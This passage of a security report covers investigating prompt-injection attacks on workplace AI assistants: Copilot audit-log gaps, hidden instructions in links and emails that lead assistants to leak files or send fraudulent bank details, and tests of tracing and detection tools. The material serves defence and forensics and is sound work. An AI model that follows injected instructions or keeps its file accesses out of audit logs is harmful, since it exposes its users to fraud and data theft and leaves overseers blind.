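The method also depends on preparation. TechInformed lists the requirements as including licences for four Microsoft security products, senior administrator rights and a configured Sentinel workspace. The set-up includes a connector that copies Copilot's audit records into Sentinel. Lowe (2026) announced its public preview in February in *The Microsoft Copilot Data Connector for Microsoft Sentinel*. The connector collects several record types, including scheduled prompts and Outlook automations. These are worth checking early after an injection because they let Copilot act when the executive isn't there, so an attacker could hide a means of persistence in them.

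The playbook also includes a search for company-built agents that people can use without signing in. TechInformed notes that these agents' activity is harder to attribute to a named person.

### The files Copilot did not log

An investigator who reads an empty AccessedResources list wants to conclude that Copilot opened nothing. Until August 2025 that conclusion was unsafe.

*Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, published by the security-training company Pistachio, reports that some file accesses were missing from Copilot's audit log. Pistachio's Zack Korman noticed the problem on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that relied on the log. When he asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit record listed the file, but if he also asked Copilot not to link to it, he got the same summary and the audit record didn't list it. This worked on any file, including ones he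 had never opened through Copilot.

No other record made up for the loss, so the investigator had nothing to compare the Copilot record against. When a person opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage service, the system logs a file-access event. When Copilot opens the file on her behalf, the access appears only in the Copilot record. Korman thinks this design is right, since the user didn't open the file herself.

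He reported the flaw at once. Microsoft marked his report as "reproducing" on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft had not told him of any fix. On 2 August Microsoft said it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August. An investigator should treat 17 August as the end of the gap, because nobody outside Microsoft knows how much the July change fixed.

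Korman then learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had found and disclosed the problem about a year earlier. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Bargury's talk was at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Anyone who followed that conference could therefore have known the trick for a year while Microsoft's customers still trusted their logs.

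Microsoft gave the flaw no CVE number. It told Korman that it issues CVEs when customers need to do something to stay protected, and that here it would update Copilot itself. Korman replied with a link to Microsoft's policy, which contradicted this. According to heise online, Microsoft had promised the year before to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install. Microsoft then said it had issued no CVE because it had rated this flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this matches the policy, though he disagrees with the policy. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers about the flaw.

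Korman objects that customers did have something to do. A hospital that relies on the log to show who saw patient records would need to know that the log was incomplete, and so would a company that had used it as evidence in a lawsuit. Korman has much the better argument. Microsoft's reason addresses whether Copilot was safe after the fix, but investigators need records of what happened before it, and the fix did not restore the missing entries.

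His claim that any organisation with Copilot probably has a wrong log goes a little further than his evidence. He did see the omission happen by accident, but he could not provide a screenshot because Copilot had cut off his chat history, and nobody has published a count of how often it happened. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* adds no independent support because its only source is his post. heise online's headline says that Copilot "falsified" the logs, which suggests that it added false entries, but the fault was that entries were missing.

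Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix a few days after Microsoft released it. The tester asked Copilot to find a document and summarise it without a link or a reference, and this time the audit record listed the files. This confirms that the fix works against Korman's trick, but the test used only one prompt on one company's system, so other wordings might still keep files out of the record.

Korman wrote about dishonest employees, but the flaw matters at least as much for prompt injection. A few words in the request were enough to keep a file out of the log, and an injected message adds words to a request. Nobody has reported testing whether injected text had the same effect, but it seems likely that it did, because Aim Labs got Copilot to leave a malicious email out of its cited sources in much the same way.

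### A second gap, and a repair that did not last

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, found another logging gap the same summer, this time in the record of changes to an agent's settings. For *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), its researchers made each change and compared the events that appeared in the log with those Microsoft said it recorded. Four of the listed events were missing. Someone with editing rights could remove an agent's sign-in requirement, turn off the detailed recording of its conversations, share it with other staff and publish the new version without leaving an entry in the audit log. That person could then question the agent from outside as an anonymous visitor. Those questions would go unrecorded too, because Microsoft writes its Copilot interaction record only for users who have signed in.

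Datadog reported this on 2 September 2025, and its October tests showed all four events in the log. In November, two were missing again. Microsoft prepared another fix, after which one event appeared some of the time. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells a product that reads these logs, but it published its test steps and a dated record of its exchanges with Microsoft, so others can check its account.

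Datadog also waited 24 hours before it counted an event as missing, because entries can arrive late. Half an hour after its changes, it could see only two related entries. A team that finds nothing in the log on the morning of an attack should therefore search it again the next day.

Both discoveries came from people who performed an action and then checked whether it had been logged. Any customer can run the same test with a harmless file. If the finance chief's company had asked Copilot to open a marked document in each application she uses, and had checked the log a day later, it would have known before an attack which of her activities leave a record.

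### Assistants from other companies

An executive may well use several assistants, including some that her company never bought. Microsoft's audit system has one record type for outside assistants that the company has registered and another for those it hasn't, which Microsoft can observe only through the company's network or browser controls. The ordinary subscription excludes all records of the second type and some of the first. The company will have these records only if it switched on separate billing before the attack, and Microsoft keeps them for 180 days.

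Connecting ChatGPT Enterprise or a Claude business product to company files splits the evidence between two vendors. According to Microsoft, outside assistants use connectors to fetch SharePoint files on behalf of a signed-in user, then process them on systems outside the customer's Microsoft environment. The split follows from how connectors work, although Microsoft sells a rival product and has an interest in making them sound dangerous. Microsoft may be able to show that a connector fetched the acquisition files, but the other vendor has to show which instruction led to the fetch and what happened to the contents. The same division arises with Google's Gemini if the mail is in Google Workspace and the files are elsewhere.

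The word "enterprise" in a product's name doesn't guarantee any particular record. Before an executive starts using one of these products, the company should find out whether the product's log contains text or only identifiers, and whether it lists every tool call, including failed ones. The company should also know how long the vendor keeps each kind of record, and whether it can export the records without the vendor's help.

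What is recorded may differ between forms of the same product. An assistant that runs on the executive's own computer, or operates her browser, works through pages where she has already signed in, so its activity appears in the mail service as an ordinary session of hers. If the vendor's log doesn't cover that form of the product, the company cannot tell the assistant's clicks from her own. Microsoft says its logging also excludes some of the channels through which people reach Copilot Studio agents.

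### How much of an executive's conversation to keep

The arguments so far support keeping everything. If a company stored the full text of every exchange between its finance chief and her assistant, an investigator would have her Monday request, the response and perhaps the hidden instructions.

An archive of the executive's conversations with the assistant would be among the company's most sensitive records. She may have asked the assistant to compare two employees she might dismiss, or to go over the weak points of a bid. Some of the material would be legally privileged. Anyone who can search the archive can read it, and that may include security analysts who have no right to open the underlying files. An attacker who gained access to the archive could read it without having to trick the assistant.

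Keeping these records also creates a risk in litigation. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot opened certain files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as possibly relevant. Copilot may have opened a file only briefly while searching for an answer. Deleting the conversation text but keeping the audit log does not remove this risk, because the log still lists the files.

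Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* describes a Purview feature that lets a company monitor prompts and responses and flag risky ones, but warns that it can be costly.

For most companies, the best compromise is probably to keep the text of executives' exchanges for a limited period and restrict access to it. A search might need approval from both the general counsel and the head of security, for example, and the system should record who looked. The period has to be longer than an attack is likely to stay hidden. The finance chief's company took nine days to notice, and ZombieAgent's design allowed thefts weeks after the first contact, so a 30-day limit would be risky and several months would be safer. A company can defend keeping nothing for legal reasons, but its board should know that the company will probably never learn exactly what an injected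 instruction told the assistant to do.

### Signs that something is wrong

Microsoft's two flags are the most direct signal of an attack, but neither confirms that an attack succeeded. TechInformed reports that the playbook treats a true value for JailbreakDetected as a possible attempt, not a confirmed attack. A true value for XPIADetected means that the software detected an injection in a file, but Copilot may not have followed it. If the same software blocks what it detects, many flagged items will be failed attacks. A successful attack is more likely to be one that the software missed, in which case the flag would be set to false. EchoLeak, for example, got past Microsoft's injection classifier.

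Unusual volume is another sign. The playbook suggests a closer look when one user produces more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but it warns that heavy users, automated workflows and testing can also exceed that number. Software can generate many of the entries without anyone typing. In *Copilot Usage Data Isn’t Sufficiently Granular, but the aiInteractionHistory API Might Help*, Redmond found that 338 of 1,047 Copilot interactions, about a third, were automatic. His data came from a different interface, so the proportion may not hold for the audit log.

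The threshold also works poorly in the finance chief's case. One audit record usually covers one prompt and its response, so everything the assistant did for the attacker on Monday morning might appear as a single event. A company would do better to count the resources inside each event, or to look for an event that combines an outsider's email with files under the strictest sensitivity label. Even these checks are difficult to apply to executives, because their ordinary work ranges across the whole company.

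Outgoing activity is more promising, because an attacker who wants data has to get it out somehow. The signs include:

- a calendar event with a long description that outsiders can see
- a new mail-forwarding rule
- a message about payments to someone the executive rarely writes to
- a request from her browser to an unfamiliar address just after an answer from the assistant

The last of these can miss data that attackers route through trusted services, as EchoLeak did with Teams. Malicious incoming links can also use trusted domains. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that SearchLeak began with a link to Microsoft's own domain, which ordinary link filters let through.

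Links that contain a ready-made prompt are still worth searching for. Microsoft reports numerous real attempts to use such links to plant lasting recommendations in an assistant's memory, a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Its count does not show how many succeeded. The links work on several products, including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. Unusually, the attacker's instruction is in the web address itself, so a company that keeps full addresses in its mail or web logs can read it even if it stores no prompts.

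People may be the best detectors. In the invented case, the accounts team found the attack by asking about a bank account. A colleague who gets an odd request from the finance chief knows how she normally writes and what she normally asks for, and no flag in the audit log can take all of that into account. But people detect attacks late, because they notice only when an attack reaches them, and one that only reads files may never reach anyone.

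### A finance analyst and a hidden instruction

Microsoft's playbook of March 2026 describes an attack that would trigger almost none of these signals. A finance analyst gets an email with a link to an article on a trusted news site. The address ends with a "#" followed by an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and summarise the article as highly negative. Browsers use the part after "#" only to find a place on the page and don't send it to the website. But the analyst's AI summary tool copies the whole address into its prompt. When she clicks "summarise", the model receives the attacker's instruction along with the article.

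The tool produces a slanted summary, which could distort an investment decision if she passes it on to the person deciding. It opens no confidential file and sends nothing out, so there is no disclosed data to find. The only traces are the link in her email, the summary, and whatever the tool's maker recorded.

The playbook has five steps. The company finds out which AI tools its staff use, monitors their inputs and outputs, restricts which tools can reach company data, investigates odd results, and keeps its list of approved tools and its staff training up to date. Microsoft names one or more of its own products for nearly every step.

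The first step is the most valuable here because the analyst used a tool the company hadn't approved, and Copilot's audit log would contain nothing about it. The playbook is less convincing on monitoring. Microsoft predicts that suspicious behaviour will trigger a flag and that hidden instructions "cannot mislead" the summary, but the scenario is invented and Microsoft reports no test of either prediction. Software doesn't recognise a summary that is merely too gloomy as an attack, and often a person doesn't either unless she has read the article. Removing the text after "#" before the model sees it is a much more reliable defence against this trick.

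### Why most alarms are false

A fairly accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms, because malicious items are rare. Suppose the finance chief's assistant reads 10,000 emails, files and invitations, one of which contains an injection, and the detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless items. It would raise about 50 false alarms and at most one correct one. These numbers are illustrative. Microsoft's documentation defines XPIADetected but gives no error rates for it.

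The detector will flag about 50 of the 9,999 harmless items, and it has a 90% chance of flagging the malicious one. In general, if a fraction *p* of items are malicious, the detector catches a fraction *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then the share of flagged items that are malicious is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here the share of flagged items that are malicious is 0.9 / (0.9 + 50), or about 1.8%. Because more than 98 in 100 flagged items are harmless, an analyst may stop looking carefully after the first few dozen. Even catching every injection would raise the share only to about 2%. For half the flagged items to be malicious, the detector would have to flag only about one in 11,000 harmless items.

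The 90% detection rate is also optimistic against an attacker who adapts. Developers usually measure detection rates on a fixed set of known attacks, but an attacker can rewrite his message until the detector misses it, especially if he can buy the same product and test messages on it. If rewriting cut the detection rate to 30%, the analyst would still face about 50 false alarms, the share of flagged items that were real attacks would fall to about 0.6%, and the detector would miss the attack seven times in ten.

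Combining signals helps much more than tuning one of them. In the original example, a flagged item has odds of about 1 to 55 of being malicious. Suppose that within a minute of reading the item, the assistant also created a calendar event visible to outsiders, and that this is 100 times as likely after an injection as after a harmless message. The odds rise to about 1.8 to 1, a 64% chance, which justifies waking someone up. The calculation assumes that the two signals are independent among harmless items. That assumption would fail if, say, advisers' invitations tended both to trip the detector and to lead to new events.

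A report from a colleague also narrows the investigator's task. Once the accounts team has shown that something sent a false message from the finance chief's account, he has to find which of the 10,000 items caused it, rather than decide whether any of them was an attack. The detector has reduced those items to about 51. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about eight and a half hours, though there is a one-in-ten chance that the detector missed the item he is looking for.

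## Tests of methods for tracing an attack to its source

When the accounts team queries the bank details, the finance chief's company knows of only one suspicious action, an email sent from her account nine days earlier. Prompt injection is one possible cause. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. They think the main difficulty is separating what the assistant did from what its user requested, knew or intended.

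### Six explanations for one email

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Why that evidence may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The finance chief asked for the email | Her request, in the content record | She may have asked for something vaguer, such as "deal with the supplier's message" |
| An aide sent it | A session on the aide's device or under the aide's own sign-in | In a shared mailbox, the sent copy may show only her name |
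| The assistant made a mistake | A tool call that neither she nor any outside text asked for | An odd but harmless message may have prompted it |
| Someone stole her account | A sign-in from an unfamiliar device or network | A thief can use the assistant too, as in Barracuda's simulation |
| An insider sent it and blames the assistant | No matching tool call, or a suspicious message that arrived after the email went out | He could have planted a working injection himself from an outside account |
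| Injected text caused it | Outside text asking for the action, which the assistant read beforehand | Failed injections also sit in mailboxes |

The quickest way to shorten this list is to check whether the assistant sent the email. If a complete record of its tool calls doesn't show the email, a person probably sent it by hand. If the record does show it, the investigator needs the text of the request to the assistant, because an aide or a thief could have typed that request.

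Assistants also go wrong fairly often with no attacker involved. In *AgentTracer*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 logs without an injection and found that 25 of the 394 steps they could assess, about 6%, had strayed from the user's request. But a random mistake is unlikely to produce a working account number that belongs to a fraudster. If the number appears in one outside message and nowhere else in the executive's files, the assistant almost certainly got it from that message. The assistant may have followed a hidden instruction there, or it may have passed on what looked like a genuine notice.

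### Three ways of tracing an action back

Yao and colleagues sort existing tracing methods into three families and show how an attack can defeat each. In their example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a code repository. A hidden instruction on the web page makes the agent register the attacker's access key, read the user's received emails, verify the repository account and clear its working memory. The agent continues the user's task between these steps. The investigation starts from the cleared memory.

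One family of methods follows data dependencies, linking two tool calls when the output of one appears as an argument in the other. This fails here because clearing the memory takes no arguments, so no shared value connects that call to the access key.

Another family of methods scores each piece of input text by how much it contributed to the action. These methods might correctly identify the web page as the source of the memory-clearing, but they don't recover the other malicious steps or their order, so an investigator who relied on them alone would leave the attacker's key in place.

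The third family of methods removes or replaces a piece of text and checks whether the action still happens. When legitimate and malicious steps alternate, removing harmless text can also change the outcome. For example, deleting the accounts team's address from the finance chief's contacts might well have prevented the fraudulent email, even though her contacts list was not the source of the attack.

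### How AgentTracer works

AgentTracer starts with one action that somebody already considers wrong. It takes the log from the preceding user request to that action and uses a language model to identify, from the assistant's recorded reasoning, which material led to each tool call. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the user's request and material the assistant read or produced. Each successful tool call is a link from the material that led to it to whatever it produced. In the finance chief's case, one link would run from the supplier's message to the email about bank details. AgentTracer can find this link even if the message and the email share no data, provided that the reasoning mentions the message.

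AgentTracer next works out what the user authorised. A request rarely spells out every step, so the software adds general knowledge about tasks, such as that sending a file may require finding and reading it first. It then checks whether each tool call's action and target match the request and whether the call meets the request's constraints. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a user wants a payroll file summarised if the total exceeds $1 million, with only the summary going to an external auditor. Deleting the file would be the wrong action, and sending the summary to someone else would have the wrong target. Sending the whole file, or sending anything when the total is lower, would break a constraint. A tool call fails if it has even one such violation, unless the call fits another part of the request.

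Finally, AgentTracer follows the failed links backward from the suspicious action. If they lead to outside material, it reports an injection, names that material as the source and lists the failed calls as the attack chain. Otherwise, it doesn't report an injection, since the assistant may simply have made a mistake.

The walk follows only links that lead to the action it starts from, so it could miss other effects of the same message. The finance chief's assistant also put a digest of the acquisition files in a calendar invitation, but the bank details did not depend on that. A trace from the fraudulent email might therefore find the supplier's message and still miss the leak. Once investigators have found the source, they should also trace forward from it to find everything else it caused.

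### How well AgentTracer did

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks, half from the AgentDyn benchmark and half from InjecAgent. They hid these among 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 background tool calls from five months of use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A typical attack chain had about three tool calls, so background calls outnumbered them by roughly 3,000 to 1.

AgentTracer found the exact log line of the injection point in 94.17% of attacks. To score the attack chains, the researchers compared the set of tool calls it reported, *K*, with the malicious calls that human annotators had marked, *K*\*:

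precision = |*K* ∩ *K*\*| / |*K*|  and  coverage = |*K* ∩ *K*\*| / |*K*\*|

Path precision was 93.56%, meaning the reported chains included few benign steps. Coverage was 90.25%, so about one malicious step in ten was missing.

Yao and colleagues also ran seven other methods on 100 of the attacks. Two of these, Codex and OpenClaw, are general-purpose agents that read the raw logs. The other five are specialised methods, some of which they had to rebuild from published descriptions.

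| Method | Correct injection point | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| Codex | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| ARGUS | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 45% | 50% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| Agent-BOM | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |

AgentTracer is clearly the best at finding the source. AgentArmor's higher coverage has some appeal for establishing the damage, because an analyst can discard an innocent step from a list but can't assess a theft the list omits.

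Both main parts of the method contributed to its accuracy. On a separate set of 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the injection point 91% of the time. That fell to 74% when the researchers linked tool calls only by time order, and to 64% when a language model judged directly whether each step matched the request. The remaining errors came mostly from misread reasoning, different names for the same item, and the assistant's own mistakes, which added false branches.

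The tests don't show how often AgentTracer would blame an outsider for the assistant's own error. Every trace started from an action that an injection had caused. On the 100 injection-free logs, the researchers ran only the authorisation check, which wrongly failed 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.52%), and not the backward trace. AgentTracer's safeguard is that the trail must end at outside material. That may not help much with an assistant that reads a lot of email, because many of its own mistakes will also start from an email.

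### Origin and the program code

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes Origin, a tool for developers that searches a program's source code for the function call through which malicious content first entered. Developers can use the result to work out which poisoned file to remove or what the program should log in future.

In one case, GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports, had drawn false information from a poisoned document. Its source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted content. Using the log narrowed these to 1,518, which would have taken hours to check by hand. Origin maps how data flows through the program and groups the functions by what they do, such as reading outside sources, using stored memory or assembling prompts. The analyst can then ask, for example, which stored documents feed into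 a prompt that affects the final report.

Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight incidents in five open-source applications. Every investigation ended with a single, correct candidate. The first query cut the number of points the analyst had to inspect in the data-flow map by 64% to 94%, though this doesn't translate directly into lines of code or hours saved. Three existing code-analysis tools did much worse. Even when the researchers supplied the right entry point and asked the tools only to confirm it, two failed on all eight incidents and the third succeeded on one.

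Origin was tested on only eight incidents, and most customers can't meet its requirements. It needs the source code, and developers must label some of the functions (2.4% to 8.9% in these applications) by the information they handle. It also excludes agents that choose their own next step, because the code alone doesn't determine what they will do. The finance chief's assistant is such an agent, and its vendor probably holds the code. Origin would be more useful to a company that had built its own tool with a fixed sequence of steps, such as one that reads invoices and drafts payments.

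### What a real office lacks

AgentTracer needs logs that contain the user's requests, the assistant's reasoning, and every tool call with its result. Copilot's audit log doesn't contain the text of the exchange. OpenClaw comes much closer, since Gruber and Hilgert found transcripts of its conversations, reasoning and tool calls on the user's own disk. Yao and colleagues expect their method to work less well without reasoning records and cite the drop from 91% to 74% as an indication. Even complete reasoning records may mislead, because a model's stated reasons don't always match what influenced it. AgentTracer therefore accepts a stated decision only if the log contains a matching tool call.

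The method also assumes that nobody has altered the logs. That is reasonable when a vendor stores them where the assistant can't access them. But OpenClaw keeps its transcripts in the user's home directory and can run commands on the same computer, so an injected instruction might make it edit or delete them unless someone has restricted its access.

A trace must start from a known anomaly, and the finance chief's company did not have one for nine days. AgentTracer also searches back only to the most recent user request, so if a line planted in memory on Monday caused an anomaly on Thursday, the trace would stop at the memory entry. The researchers propose continuing from there into the earlier session. In an exploratory test of 45 such cases, they found the injection point more than 85% of the time, but they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

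The tests do not cover attacks that cause no tool call. An injection that only slants or shortens a summary could do serious harm without producing an action to trace. EchoLeak is a borderline case because the stolen data left through Copilot's answer rather than a tool call.

A company without a specialised tool might give the logs to a general AI model and ask what happened. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 64 actions from a simulated bank. The agents had been asked to cite their sources with labels such as "in-3", and two models then had to identify the record each citation meant. In 28 cases, this required a table linking labels to records. When the researchers withheld the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those answers happened to be right. With the table, it gave correct and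 supported answers in 24. A simple matching program, which declined to answer when the evidence was missing, made no errors in the 64 cases.

A reviewer who checked those 22 lucky guesses against the truth would conclude that the model was reliable, but a company that repeated one to a court couldn't show where it came from. Investigators should make the model cite the exact record behind each finding and then check that record themselves.

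### Removing the suspect text

Removal tests need less insight into the assistant's reasoning, since they compare only what it does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, built one into a live defence. Each time a tool returns new material, their software saves the assistant's state and reruns the next decision without carrying out any action. It tries the user's real request with the material as it arrived, then with suspected instructions cut out. It also repeats both runs with a standard question in place of the request, asking whether the material is trying to control the assistant. The most important comparison keeps the user's request fixed:

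*S* = *p*(original material) − *p*(cleaned material)

Here *p* is the share of reruns in which the assistant proposes the same action. If *S* is positive, the action depends at least partly on the text the software removed. AgentSentry can raise an alarm based on this comparison only if the runs with the standard question also support it.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry with three models, and none of 949 attacks succeeded against any of them. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.39% for each model. In a harder test, where the injected text took effect only many steps later or passed through memory or several documents, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. The researchers also designed attacks specifically to beat AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended assistant, 2 also worked against AgentSentry. Both used a false fact, such as a wrong recipient,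 with no instruction attached.

That second weakness matters for payment fraud. If a message only said that the supplier's account number had changed, a test that removed only instructions would leave the false number in place. The assistant would still pass it on, and the investigator might wrongly clear the message. An investigator should therefore also try removing the whole message.

Removal can also help to find the step at which the assistant decided on the harmful action. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, argues that this is usually not the step that carried the action out. His software keeps everything before a given step unchanged, lets the model choose again at that step, and runs the task forward many times. Changing an early step can seem to matter only because every later decision may also come out differently. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again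 still clearly changes the outcome. He also offers a way to divide responsibility when two steps cause harm only in combination. He tested both methods on small artificial examples with known answers, which shows that the calculations work but gives little evidence of how they would perform on messy office logs.

Long reruns are hard to compare because they diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent made the same choice in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time. Restarting the assistant just before the suspicious action and comparing its next decision is safer than replaying a whole morning's activity.

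### A replay test with the tools disconnected

Suppose the finance chief's company has preserved the assistant's full context from just before it wrote to the accounts team. The investigators restore that state and disconnect the tools, so that the assistant can propose an email but can't send one. If it requests a file, stand-in software returns the saved copy. Before starting, the investigators decide that any proposed email to the accounts team containing the fraudulent account number will count as the same action, even if the wording differs slightly.

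In a hypothetical test, investigators run the assistant 20 times with the supplier's message and 20 times without it. The assistant takes the action in 14 of the runs with the message and in none of the runs without it. This result would be strong evidence that the message contributed to the action.

The message clearly makes a difference. If it had no effect, the chance that all 14 appearances would fall in the runs that contained it would be about one in 600,000. The size of the effect is less certain. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate is 46% to 88% with the message and zero to 17% without it, so the 20 clean runs without the message don't prove that the assistant would never do this unprompted. Lowering the 17% limit to 1% would take nearly 370 clean runs.

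The assistant's history can help lower the upper limit. If the finance chief had asked for the same summary on 200 earlier mornings and the assistant had never sent such an email, the limit would fall to about 1.8%, assuming those mornings were similar to the Monday in question.

How the investigators alter the message also affects the result. Deleting it removes any legitimate business along with the attack, so they might also test a version with only the suspicious part neutralised. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a replay procedure with useful precautions: each item is rewritten under the same standing instruction, replay results don't guide the rewrite, and an incomplete or unclear run doesn't count as evidence that nothing happened. If the attacker sent the message twice and the investigators remove only one copy, the action may continue, making the removed copy look harmless.

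A strong positive result mostly rules out unprompted error. It doesn't show who wrote the message, which an insider could have sent to give himself an alibi. Investigators must also confirm from the original record that the assistant had read the message before it acted that Monday, because text that triggers the action in a replay may not have been there at the time.

### When the attack does not reappear

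A negative result is much weaker evidence. In an earlier pilot, Yun and colleagues had one case suitable for a removal test. They ran it twice with the suspect text and twice without, and the harmful action appeared in none of the four runs. Because the action didn't appear even with the text present, the test couldn't show whether removing the text would have mattered. Even if the action happened half the time with the text present, it would be absent from both of those runs a quarter of the time.

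Investigators may be unable to reproduce a successful but unreliable attack even in 20 runs. At the public competition's highest success rate, 8.5%, an injection would fail in all 20 runs about 17% of the time. At the lowest, 0.5%, it would fail in all 20 about 90% of the time.

Repeating a test helps account for ordinary randomness, which is unavoidable with most commercial assistants. Shah notes that models on a provider's servers can give different answers even at the setting meant to minimise variation, partly because of how the servers group requests. He found that runs could be replayed exactly when a model on a local machine handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

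Repeating the replay can't correct for changes to the system since the attack. In the nine days before the accounts team raised its question, the vendor might have replaced the model, adjusted a filter or repaired the flaw on its own servers. The replay would then test whether the attack works now, not whether it worked on that Monday. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that their confidence intervals don't account for changes by the model's provider.

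Failure to reproduce an attack is weaker evidence against a suspected message when a vendor change may have disabled the attack. Suppose investigators start with a 50% belief that the message caused the email, and that a real attack would almost certainly reappear within 20 runs on an unchanged system. If there is a 10% chance that a vendor change has disabled the attack, 20 runs without it lower their belief to about 9%. If the chance is 40%, their belief falls only to about 29%, which is far too high to clear the message.

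The best remedy is to ask the vendor to repeat the test on the version that was running that Monday, with the same filters and settings. If the vendor no longer has that version or won't run the test, the investigators should record the negative replay as inconclusive and rely more on the original logs.

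## Containing the attack and restoring the assistant

The finance chief's company can't wait for a replay test before it acts. By the time the accounts team asks its question, the assistant may have been following the instruction the attacker planted in its memory for nine days. The company has to stop further harm without deleting the records its investigators need.

### The guidance and the evidence behind it

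The most detailed instructions are in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS. The framework follows the NIST stages and adds sample playbooks, which are response plans written so that software can carry out some of the steps.

In CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection, the response depends on how the injected text reached the system. If a user typed it, responders suspend the session and review the prompts. If it is in an agent's configuration, they take the agent offline. If it came with retrieved material, as the supplier's message did, they only filter or re-rank that material before alerting the security team. A company that followed this literally would leave the finance chief's assistant running with all its tools. The playbook also has no step for handling emails the assistant has already sent.

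The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, recommends different actions for different types of incident. Monday's attack combined data exposure, prompt injection and tool abuse, so under this advice the company would disable the affected connector (the link between the assistant and a data source), stop the assistant from retrieving the message again, limit its tools to read-only access, and revoke the tokens its connectors use. The advice is short and fits this attack better than CoSAI's playbook does.

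Six cyber agencies from five countries wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which CISA (2026), one of the six, announced on 1 May. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance concludes that organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. That principle is most useful before an attack, when a company decides how much an assistant may do without being asked.

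*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, explains why ordinary response plans fit these incidents badly. Such plans assume that a system behaves the same way each time, that a patch removes the weakness, and that the evidence is in system logs and disk images. They also contain an attack by isolating a computer or disabling an account, but the equivalent for an AI assistant may stop much legitimate work. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore recommend that companies prepare graduated measures for each assistant, including a way to cut off one connector within minutes.

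Nearly all of this advice is expert judgement. CoSAI's playbooks, the Isle of Man guidance and the Cloud Security Alliance article report no trial in which one order of steps limited the damage better than another. Experiments support some narrower points, mainly about enforcing limits outside the model and what a rollback can restore.

### Whether to stop the assistant or copy the evidence first

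CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, but its containment measures for assistants with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre prioritizes stopping ongoing harm, using reversible measures.

These instructions are compatible if responders separate the steps that alter evidence from those that don't. Turning off outgoing mail leaves the prompts and memory intact, so an administrator can do it at once. Clearing the memory could destroy the only surviving copy of the attacker's words, particularly if someone has deleted the original message. It would also prevent investigators from restoring the assistant's state for an accurate replay test.

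*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a software task with the same trap. An agent has to remove leaked passwords from a code repository and recover work that colleagues lost when someone deleted their branches. Removing the passwords means discarding old versions of the code, and the lost work exists only in those versions, so an agent that removes the passwords first destroys the work permanently.

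### The finance chief's second Wednesday

This order suits a single responder. If two people are available, one should phone the accounts team immediately, because a payment could go out at any moment.

1. Stop outgoing actions. An administrator turns off the assistant's ability to send mail, create invitations, open web addresses and write to its memory, and suspends its scheduled tasks. Web access belongs on this list because ShadowLeak sent data out simply by opening an address. The administrator should use the controls of the mail service or the assistant's management console. Telling the assistant to stop is unreliable, since it may follow the attacker's text instead. The accounts team holds any payment to the new bank details, and someone phones the finance chief to ask her not to use the assistant or tidy her mailbox.

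2. Preserve the prompts, memory and settings. The company copies her conversations with the assistant, its whole memory, its standing instructions and model version, and the lists of connected applications, scheduled tasks and mail rules. It also saves the supplier's message and the calendar invitation, suspends automatic deletion, and asks the vendor to keep its own records. CoSAI stresses saving the raw output because a model usually won't produce exactly the same output again. It also recommends copying the model itself, which customers of a commercial assistant generally can't do.

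3. Revoke the assistant's tokens and its connected applications' access. This comes after copying because disconnecting an application may remove the company's access to records it holds. The delay should do little harm if the first step worked.

4. Quarantine the source message. The company moves the supplier's message to a place the assistant cannot search. Deleting it would lose evidence and might not help, since some assistants may be able to search deleted items.

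5. Search for the message in other mailboxes. The attacker may have written to the chief executive as well. Responders should search for the sender, distinctive phrases, any link, and the fraudulent account number, starting well before Monday.

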